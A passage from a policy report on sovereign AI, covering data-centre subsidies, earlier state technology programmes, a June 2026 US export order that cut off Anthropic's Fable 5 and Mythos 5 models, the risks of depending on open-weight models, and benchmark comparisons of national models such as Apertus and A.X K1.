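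Selling AI brings a country profits, wages and tax revenue that it would not get from using AI alone. Kendall said that 5 percent of a trillion-dollar world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. But Britain would gain less than that revenue, because a British chip designer would pay a large part of it to the foreign factories that make its chips. The gain would be what was left, minus what the same engineers would have earned the country in other work.

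### Jobs and additionality in data centres

Politicians like data centres partly because voters can see them. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, described a closed soap factory in Warrington that was becoming an AI data centre, with "new skilled jobs" for the town (*Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, June 2026). At Davos, Jensen Huang promised well-paid work for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers in every country that builds AI infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly.

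Most of that work ends when construction does. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and its legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and about 50 once it is running, roughly half of them contractors. A data centre can still pay substantial local taxes, but a town that loses a factory and gains a data centre should not expect nearly as many permanent jobs.

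Jobs at a site that receives tax relief are additional only if the company would otherwise have stayed away. Suppose a government gives €100 million in tax relief to a site with 50 permanent jobs. If the relief brought the company there, each job cost €2 million. If such relief changes only one company's decision in four, each job gained costs €8 million on average, because the other three companies also receive relief but would have come anyway.

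Estimates of how often incentives change where companies invest vary widely. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed the research on American business incentives in 2018 and concluded that they typically change between 2 and 25 percent of location decisions. Virginia's audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data-centre investment under the state's tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Both could be right, because servers are most of a data centre's cost and owners replace them every few years, so a sales-tax exemption is worth a great deal, and a company can easily build in a neighbouring state.

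The Virginian result is less encouraging for a national government than it looks, because a data centre that moves from Maryland to Virginia adds nothing to American output. A country may reasonably pay to bring the machines within its borders, but it is then paying for their location and should describe the expense as a cost of security or autonomy. The same test applies to compute vouchers, since a voucher only lowers the bill if the start-up would have rented the GPUs anyway.

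*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that governments judge support for private infrastructure by its additionality (whether the project would go ahead without public money), local benefits, financial risk to the public and long-term costs, as well as by gross investment and promised jobs. Canada has a good opportunity to do this. Its government has received more than 160 proposals for large sovereign data centres, according to *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, and is judging them on seven criteria: economic benefits, sovereignty, energy, Indigenous participation, readiness, performance, and cost and structure. Additionality is not among them, and "readiness" could favour the projects that least need help. Officials could track the rejected proposals. If most go ahead without public money, the subsidies to the winners probably achieved little.

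### Earlier attempts to catch up

Governments have tried for decades to catch up in technologies that foreign firms dominate. The costs below are not adjusted for inflation and cover different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Programme | Aim | Public cost | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | More than $400 million | 1982–1992, with a short follow-on | Working prototypes, almost no commercial use |
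| Quaero (France, at first with Germany) | A European search engine for text, sound and video | €99 million in French aid | Announced 2005, ended 2013 | Research and specialised tools, no rival to Google |
| Gaia-X (Germany and France, then wider) | A federation of European cloud services under common rules | No single budget; roughly €200 million in planned German grants | Since 2019 | Standards and data-sharing projects, no large European cloud |
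| Airbus (France, Germany, Britain, Spain) | A rival to American makers of large airliners | $18 billion in subsidies from 1968 to 2006, by the American government's account of a trade ruling | About 20 years to the first profit | More deliveries than Boeing from 2003 |
| Taiwanese chips | An industry based on licensed technology | About $10 million for the first project, then nearly half of TSMC's starting capital | From the mid-1970s | TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker |
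| South Korean chips | Memory chips for export | Over half of a $110 million joint research project, plus cheap credit | About a decade from 1983 | Samsung, the largest maker of memory chips by 1993 |

The amount spent does not explain why some state-backed technology projects succeeded and others failed. Japan spent far more on its Fifth Generation computer project than Taiwan spent on its first chip project. Airbus and Concorde, the supersonic airliner that France and Britain developed in the same years, were both extremely expensive, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

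Sales to foreign customers are a better clue to whether state support is working. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) describes how South Korea tied cheap loans to results, especially exports. Exporting was a harder test than persuading a ministry at home, because an American computer maker would not buy a bad memory chip. TSMC faced the same test from the start, since it made chips to order for other companies, many of them American. Airbus went well over a year in the 1970s with almost no sales, which picked up after an American carrier, Eastern Air Lines, borrowed four aircraft and then ordered 23 in 1978. Japan's Fifth Generation project faced no such test. Japanese computer companies lent it researchers but showed little interest in selling the machines, and in 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone.

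Successful programmes also had backers willing to wait for returns. Air France and Lufthansa, both state-controlled at the time, bought early Airbus aircraft, and governments lent money that Airbus repaid only if the aircraft sold. Samsung used money from its other businesses to cover years of losses on chips. By contrast, Quaero lost its main partner within two years, when Germany left to fund a separate project called Theseus. Gaia-X never offered a product for sale. It wrote rules for a federation whose members soon included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group.

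How predictably the technical target changes matters at least as much. Airliners did much the same job in 1990 as in 1970, so Airbus had twenty years to learn to build them well. Chips changed quickly but predictably, with each generation packing more transistors into the same area, so Taiwan could start with an old process licensed from the American company RCA and work its way forward. The Fifth Generation's planners bet on special machines for logical reasoning, which lost their advantage as ordinary microprocessors rapidly improved. Quaero's engineers were trying to catch up with Google, which constantly changed its product.

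Current AI programmes look mixed by these standards. Patient demand is the easiest part for a state to supply, and Canada's government plans to be an "anchor customer" for the country's AI firms. Export discipline is rarer. A developer that builds a model for a ministry's own offices has a guaranteed user, and may never learn that foreign customers would have refused it. Kendall's chip plan is better in this respect, because winning 5 percent of a world market requires customers beyond the British government. Firms have a steadier target in parts of the supply chain, such as chip materials, cooling and power equipment, than in frontier models, which developers replace within months. That fits the advice in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) to invest in existing strengths and rely on trusted partners for the rest.

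These six cases are weak evidence, however, because writers on industrial policy choose them for their outcomes. They pick TSMC because it succeeded and Quaero because it disappointed, then look for differences between them. Other countries protected their own computer makers or backed chip firms that are now largely forgotten, and some of those programmes surely had patient customers and clear targets too. Firms may also export because they are already good, not become good by exporting. South Korea and Taiwan had well-trained, inexpensive engineers and easy access to American buyers, and Samsung benefited when a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up the price of memory chips.

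Nathan Lane, an economist at Oxford, avoided part of this problem in *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025). He compared the heavy industries that South Korea targeted from 1973 with manufacturing industries it did not target, and tracked both after the support ended in 1979. The targeted industries grew faster and stayed larger, and the firms that bought from them also gained. This comparison does not depend on picking a famous winner, but it covers a single country that did unusually well, and officials there may have chosen industries that would have grown anyway.

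## Can a country be cut off from foreign AI?

The autonomy argument depends on a real risk that a foreign supplier will cut off access. For American allies, that risk was hypothetical until June 2026, when a US government order made two of the most capable AI models unavailable to everyone outside the United States and, for a time, to everyone inside it.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer networks could use it.

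On 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. American officials believed that users could get around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed that this justified the order but said it would comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

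The order took effect so quickly because it was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the licence requirement also covered Canadians and Germans. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this worldwide reach unprecedented. The Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud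 software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sees the model's replies but not its weights. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, when a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the order, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

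He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos to defend their networks therefore waited longer than the public did for Fable.

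European politicians responded within a day. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI "an infrastructure that others can unplug" (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Bruno Retailleau and Jordan Bardella, on the French right, both concluded that France should back its own AI companies, such as Mistral. The European Commission was more measured. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

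President Macron took a similar position on 17 June at the G7 summit, hosted by France. Newsday (2026) reported that he thought it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. He also explored a plan to give Europeans access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Macron and the Commission both accepted that governments may need to restrict a dangerous model, but they objected to Washington's decision to restrict it by nationality.

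### Three tiers of countries

American export controls had been moving in this direction since October 2022, when Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips bound for China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, trace the next steps. The two researchers, at the University of Surrey in England, describe the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. It sorted the world into three tiers:

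- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, had preferential access to American chips.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost none.
- All the others faced caps on the computing power they could import. Poland was in this middle tier although it belongs to NATO, and so were Switzerland and Israel.

The framework was also the first American rule to control the export of model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Open-weight models were exempt.

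Allies in the middle tier objected strongly. On 13 May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The administration did not replace the rule, but the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, remained in force. Lutnick relied on that law in June 2026.

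Foreign governments may have been worse off without the framework. It was intrusive, but a government could read it, see its own tier and plan. The June letter came with no published criteria, and the eighteen allies the framework had favoured lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how one state can gain this kind of power over others. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. They call the use of either "weaponised interdependence". One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for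 international payments. The United States has used SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 American pressure helped push Iranian banks out of the system.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of companies in one or two countries. The June order bound Anthropic itself, so customers who reached Fable through another company's cloud lost it too. The panopticon effect is also possible, because Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and the CLOUD Act could let American law enforcement demand it. There is no sign that Washington used the Fable data this way.

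The theory fits June 2026 badly in one respect, because Lutnick asked European governments for nothing. Their citizens lost access because of a measure he justified by citing China and Russia. A chokepoint is also most useful to a state that can choose its targets. SWIFT can disconnect a named bank, but Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the order also hurt American businesses. That harm is a good reason to expect such orders to be rare and short.

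It may not last, however. The 26 June letter replaced a blanket ban with a list of approved users, and as AI companies get better at checking who their customers are, Washington will be able to exclude one country without affecting others. It could then trade access for concessions. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States, Woodward and Rogoyski report. A letter to Lutnick on the website of Senator Cotton's office openly urges the government to get foreign customers building on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies".

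### Why Europe built its own satellites

Allies have faced a similar problem before, with satellite navigation. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), which could cause position errors of up to 100 metres. It kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis even after that. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, although the Pentagon had lobbied against it. Russia rebuilt its GLONASS network and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that when one state controls something the whole world depends on, even its allies will duplicate it because they can never fully trust its assurances.

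This history is reasonable evidence of what governments will do about AI, but weaker evidence that they will be right. Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016, and the United States never cut Europe off from GPS in the years before that. Galileo has still been a useful backup. When it failed for most of a week in July 2019, phones and cars kept working with GPS because Europe and the United States had agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible. But Galileo and Airbus could succeed despite arriving late because their targets were steady, and a frontier model cannot, because its target keeps moving.

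Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances of continued access are even less credible for AI than for GPS, because private firms answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. But commercial interests could equally make the assurances more credible. An AI company would lose sales if it were ordered to cut off foreign customers, so it has a reason to fight the order, while the American military, which runs GPS, loses no sales when it denies a signal.

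### Reasons to worry less

A company's need for foreign customers gives it a motive to lobby against a cut-off and probably helps to shorten one, but the company cannot refuse a lawful order just because it would hurt sales. Optimists usually point to this foreign revenue, and Macron warned at the G7 that American AI firms could lose value if they switched access off like a light. Anthropic had already shut the models down when it objected publicly on the evening of the order, and its staff were negotiating at the Commerce Department by the following Monday.

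The interruption was also brief and fairly mild. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few users outside Anthropic's early testers can have depended on it heavily. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had lost a model they were piloting, but those pilots can only just have begun. Users could also go back to Anthropic's previous models, so they lost only the advantage of the best model over the next best for 19 days, or about 5 percent of a year. If a ministry values that advantage at €10 million a year, the June order cost it about €500,000. An order that lasted a year, or covered every model from one American company, would cost far more.

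The June case gives little idea of how likely that is, because it is a single episode that ended when one minister changed his mind. Officials were also cautious about OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Washington has never, on the public record, singled out an ally and kept it from American models.

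Open-weight models are a better reason for calm, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country holds on its own machines. These models are also improving. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, so ordinary customers would not have had such capable tools. A defender relying on Kimi K3 would still have had a clearly weaker system for this kind of work, though the difference would matter much less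 for summarising documents or answering citizens' questions.

### Who could take away an open model?

The open weights behind national AI projects come mainly from the United States. CNAS finds that three-fifths of the foreign models governments have built on are American, with Meta's Llama the most common. Governments hardly used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries are now based on them: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

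Neither government can easily recall a model that is already public. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the United States had dropped most of the restrictions. But a government can stop its companies from publishing the next model, or make existing ones awkward to use.

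American politicians are considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the administration might impose them, a group writing for 179 start-up founders and companies urged it to keep the models available. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that same week.

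On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American business. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that China gives such models away as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and that it has begun to charge for them. The chairmen recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to replace them, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid about $5 billion to remove.

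The comparison is only partly convincing. A telecoms network needs its maker's parts and updates for years. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb, one of the companies in the investigation, runs its customised Chinese models on servers in the United States, and that both it and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees they had no contract with a Chinese developer and had paid none. Alibaba, which made Airbnb's models, could not turn them off. The chairmen are more convincing about the difficulty of switching, since DoorDash estimated that it could need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. They also warn that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and running a private copy does not reduce that risk.

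Washington can attach conditions to the chips and cloud services that most foreign governments need, even though a committee report is not a law and an American law would not bind a ministry in Uganda. The United Arab Emirates is in an awkward position because one of its national projects is built on a Chinese model, while its access to American chips depends on limiting its ties to China. Beijing could also order its companies to keep their best models private. Existing copies would still run but would slowly go out of date.

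### What would have helped on 13 June

Suppose a health ministry in an allied country had built a service on Fable 5 and found it offline on the Saturday morning. A better contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 available, because a contract cannot override an export control. It would not have given the ministry any warning either, since Anthropic had no notice to pass on. It could have secured a refund or an automatic switch to an older Claude model. Buying through a second cloud company would not have helped if that company also supplied Fable, but a model from a second developer would have kept the service running.

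An agreement between governments could offer more protection. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states seek assurances like those they already seek for energy supplies, such as published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation and exemptions for allies. CNAS, writing for an American audience, also wants Washington to make access more predictable. The United States could still break such a promise in an emergency, but it would have to do so openly.

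The ministry would have been safest with the weights of a good open model on its own disks and enough domestic computing power to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise regularly testing the switch to the local model and not relying on a website that hosts the weights, since a government can shut that down too. They estimate that enough domestic capacity for a state's sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a small country might sensibly store a smaller model that its machines can handle.

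A home-trained model would have done the same job that Saturday but no better, because it too would have run on domestic machines, probably with foreign chips, and would have been weaker than Fable. Its advantage would come later, if American and Chinese developers both stopped publishing good weights. CNAS says that more governments are training models from scratch because they fear a cut-off, and such models now make up about 40 percent of all national model projects.

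None of these measures would have replaced Mythos 5 for hospital networks or power companies trying to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did. Those outside the United States could only hope to be included on Lutnick's list.

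## How well do national AI models work?

During the June 2026 shutdown, a model trained domestically would have been no more useful to a ministry than a downloaded one. Any reason to train a national model must therefore depend on how well it performs the rest of the time, especially in the country's own language.

### Two routes to a national model

A small company can fine-tune a foreign open-weight model with a few GPUs, and the government can then run the model as it likes. But the government rarely knows what the original developer trained the model on, and depends on that developer for the next version. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief called the company's new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach.

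Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameters and trillions of tokens of text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) puts the main training run of Switzerland's larger model at about 6 million GPU-hours. Renting the GPUs at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $12 million to $18 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The electricity alone cost over a million francs, according to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

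South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but it took at most 2.7 million GPU-hours to train. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 33 billion of those parameters for each token. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a planned training budget of about 2.5 × 10^24 calculations, a fortieth of the level at which the Biden administration's framework would have placed export controls on a closed model's weights.

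Training from scratch lets a government check afterwards what went into the model, but the model is still not entirely domestic. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the successor model's English web text came mainly from an Nvidia dataset, and that the company generated its synthetic training data partly with other developers' open models.

CNAS reports that 40 percent of national AI projects train a model from scratch, most of them with under 70 billion parameters. That share is uncertain, because CNAS also counts 21 such projects out of about 63, which is a third. Only 25 projects disclose a foreign base model, and 14 of them use Llama. Use of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, is growing. Chavez found one new national project based on it in every quarter of 2025, while no government announced a new project based on the French Mistral models after February of that year.

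The models below differ greatly in size, and all of them came out alongside much stronger commercial ones.

| National model | Presented | Route | Parameters | Frontier models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | September 2025 | From scratch | 8 billion and 70 billion | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| K2 Think (UAE) | September 2025 | Adapted from Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
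| A.X K1 (South Korea) | January 2026 | From scratch | 519 billion | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| Sarvam (India) | February 2026 | From scratch | 30 billion and 105 billion | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | August 2026 | From scratch | 688 billion | GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 |

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They published the weights, training data and code, and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it is not in English.

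In its own team's tests, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 67.2 percent on SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions about Switzerland in English and the country's four national languages. Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size and nine months older, scored 74.3 percent, and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 scored 71.0 percent. On INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions in 44 languages whose lead author also worked on Apertus, Llama scored 71.9 percent and Apertus scored 58.2 percent.

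Apertus did worse in science and mathematics. It scored 30.6 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science where guessing gives 25 percent, while Llama scored 59.6. GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, scored about 86 percent on that test's hardest questions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that they had not yet used the reinforcement learning that other developers use to improve mathematics and coding.

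Apertus does have one clear success in language, translating Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has only around 60,000 speakers. From the standard written form into German, Apertus scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 35.6 for Llama 3.3. It also scored higher in the other five written varieties, in both directions.

The canton of Ticino has found a use that suits these strengths. Its staff translate sensitive documents between Italian, German, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. They may use online tools such as DeepL only within strict data-protection rules, which sometimes means removing personal details by hand. A local company, Artificialy, tuned the smaller Apertus for translation so that the canton could run it in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the company's scores:

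| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before tuning | 90% |
| Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B, before tuning | 92% |
| Apertus 8B, after tuning | 94% |

CNAS cites this case as a national model translating better than Llama Scout. Apertus did score higher, but the winning version had special training in translation, and EPFL gives no score for a Llama with the same training. The company that sells the tool also ran the test. The comparison does show that a small model can be good enough, since Llama Scout has 109 billion parameters, more than 13 times as many as the winning Apertus.

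Artificialy's tool had previously run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, so the canton did not need a Swiss model to keep its documents private. The canton preferred Apertus partly because officials could see its training data. That is a reasonable preference for a public body worried about copyright, and few foreign models allow such inspection.

About 100 of the canton's employees were to test the tool first. Wider use is hard to measure. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads after a year, but one organisation can download a model many times. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments. One is at Bajour, a Basel news site, where journalists use the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026).

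Other potential users have held back. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. The July 2026 version, Apertus 1.5, gave more useful answers than the first, but it was still worse than commercial models at keeping to the sources it was given. Liip has not used it for clients. Even at Artificialy, a satisfied customer, one manager said the original model was two years behind the best American ones at launch.

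### South Korea's competition

To get closer to the frontier, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in 2025 to build models from scratch, planning to eliminate some at each stage. SK Telecom compared its first entry, A.X K1, with two Chinese open-weight models released in August and September 2025. All three models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Test in Korean | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
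|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU (general knowledge) | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| KMMLU-Pro (professional exams) | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| CLIcK (culture and language) | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| KoBALT (linguistics) | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| HRM8K (mathematics) | 89.4 | 84.3 | 83.9 |

SK Telecom takes A.X K1's KMMLU result as proof of a superior understanding of Korean, but the model beat GLM-4.6 by just 0.3 points. On KoBALT, which tests knowledge of the language itself, A.X K1 scored more than ten points below two general-purpose models from Chinese companies. When the models answered directly, without reasoning first, A.X K1 came last on all four Korean knowledge tests that SK Telecom reported.

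A.X K1 was further behind the frontier models. It scored 74.0 percent on the hardest GPQA questions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 92 percent two months earlier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, A.X K1 scored 8.6 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 percent.

Progress since then has been quick. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 512 newer Nvidia chips over about 70 days, and reports gains of more than 30 points over A.X K1 on some tests. It says A.X K2 now outperforms strong open-weight models on KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK. The company runs and publishes these comparisons itself, as most developers do.

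The government's evaluation is a useful outside check. The ministry dropped two teams in the first round, including Naver Cloud, whose model reused a component of Qwen and failed the ministry's standard of independence. Four teams entered the second round in August 2026, including Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined late. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25.

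Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. It won the benchmark part of the Korean competition and was still eliminated. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the scores that the ministry released after Motif asked for them:

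| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's disadvantage with users was larger than its advantage on benchmarks. Four teams are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that a leaderboard is a poor way to judge a public service. The ministry credited SK Telecom with large-scale commercial deployments and Upstage with bringing its model to the web portal Daum, but Lee gives no user numbers for either.

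### India and the Emirates

India and the United Arab Emirates have each adapted existing models and trained new ones from scratch. In May 2025, the Indian start-up Sarvam released a model adapted from one of Mistral's. In February 2026, it presented two models trained from scratch on GPUs subsidised by the government's IndiaAI Mission. Joshi (2026) writes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that the Sarvam initiative is meant to support all 22 of India's official languages. Schools and health services are beginning to use it, and rural patients can seek medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp.

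The model suits these patients, many of whom would struggle with an English-language service, but Joshi does not say how many people use the service or how accurate its advice is. Sarvam's published comparisons are mainly between its larger model and open models of similar size, so they do not show whether Gemini would give a Marathi-speaking patient a better answer.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 developed the UAE's K2 Think, which they presented as a small model that could rival far larger ones at reasoning. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that about half of the problems in one of its mathematics tests were also in its training data, which makes that score nearly meaningless. Chavez calls K2 Think a flagship sovereign model, but it was built on a Chinese base model. In January 2026 the university released a second version built on its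 own 70-billion-parameter base model.

The 2023 version of Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute, had 180 billion parameters, took about 7 million GPU-hours to train and was among the strongest open models of its day. Developers elsewhere soon overtook it, although the institute did not lack money or chips. The institute has since concentrated on models of 34 billion parameters or fewer, including Arabic ones that it says outscore Llama and Qwen models twice their size on Arabic tests.

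### Are general models already as good in local languages?

General models do well in languages with plenty of written text and much worse in others. On MMLU-ProX, a 2025 benchmark with the same difficult questions in many languages, models that scored over 70 percent in English scored around 40 percent in Swahili. On MILU, a benchmark from the same period with exam questions in 11 Indian languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, at a little over 70 percent. Models tuned for a particular Indian language did barely better than guessing. Today's models are much stronger than those tested, so the gaps have probably narrowed.

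National developers have not shown that their models beat the best general models in their own languages. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Upstage, comes closest. It reports that Solar Open 2 had the highest average score on Korean tests among the models compared, but the closed models in that comparison were the fast, cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best ones.

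A Korean study, *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, November 2026), helps explain why local training data may not be enough. It found that a model could answer 61 percent of 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks just by recalling a fact, so many of the published scores measure memory. Real work more often means applying a rule to a case. To test this, the researchers wrote 287 questions that required the same knowledge as existing ones but made it harder to apply.

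The study tested three Korean models, including A.X K1. Misapplied knowledge caused 37 percent of their errors on the original questions and 77 percent on the harder ones. Such errors persisted even when the researchers supplied the relevant facts, so more Korean text would not fix them. The study deliberately started from questions that were difficult for the Korean models, so its results are a poor guide to their overall accuracy. It is also not fully independent, because some of its authors work for a data company in SK Telecom's consortium.

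The language argument for national models is therefore strongest for small languages that large companies neglect, where the main shortage is training data. The Apertus team published its Romansh training material, so Meta or Google could now use it too. For Korean, the evidence supports at most a modest advantage for national models, which the next general model could erase.

A model can reflect a country's culture in its values as well as its knowledge. Apertus trailed Llama on every test of cultural knowledge that its team reported, but the team could still decide how the model should handle controversial subjects, and based this on Swiss constitutional values. A government may reasonably want that choice. It can get much of the same control by adapting a foreign model, although it will then know less about what the model retains from its original training.

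A weaker national model can be the right choice for an office that must keep its documents confidential, because the office can't send its files to Gemini, even though Gemini scores higher. The national model should instead be compared with the best model the office could run on its own machines. Apertus compares well for Ticino's migration office, which needs accurate translation in several languages. But Artificialy says that Apertus 1.5 is still behind other open-weight models on tasks that take several steps without human help, and a ministry could run one of those models just as privately.

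## Does a country that does not build its own AI fall behind?

National models trail the best commercial ones, and governments keep paying for them partly because they expect a country that stops trying to end up much further back. Tony Blair, Britain's former prime minister, calls AI a revolution that "leaders cannot opt out of" in the foreword to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from his policy institute. But the paper advises most countries against building frontier models, so a government can share the fear without drawing the usual conclusion from it. The argument from the fear to a national AI programme has four premises:

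1. AI will largely decide which countries are rich and which are militarily strong.
2. An early lead compounds, so a country that starts late cannot catch up.
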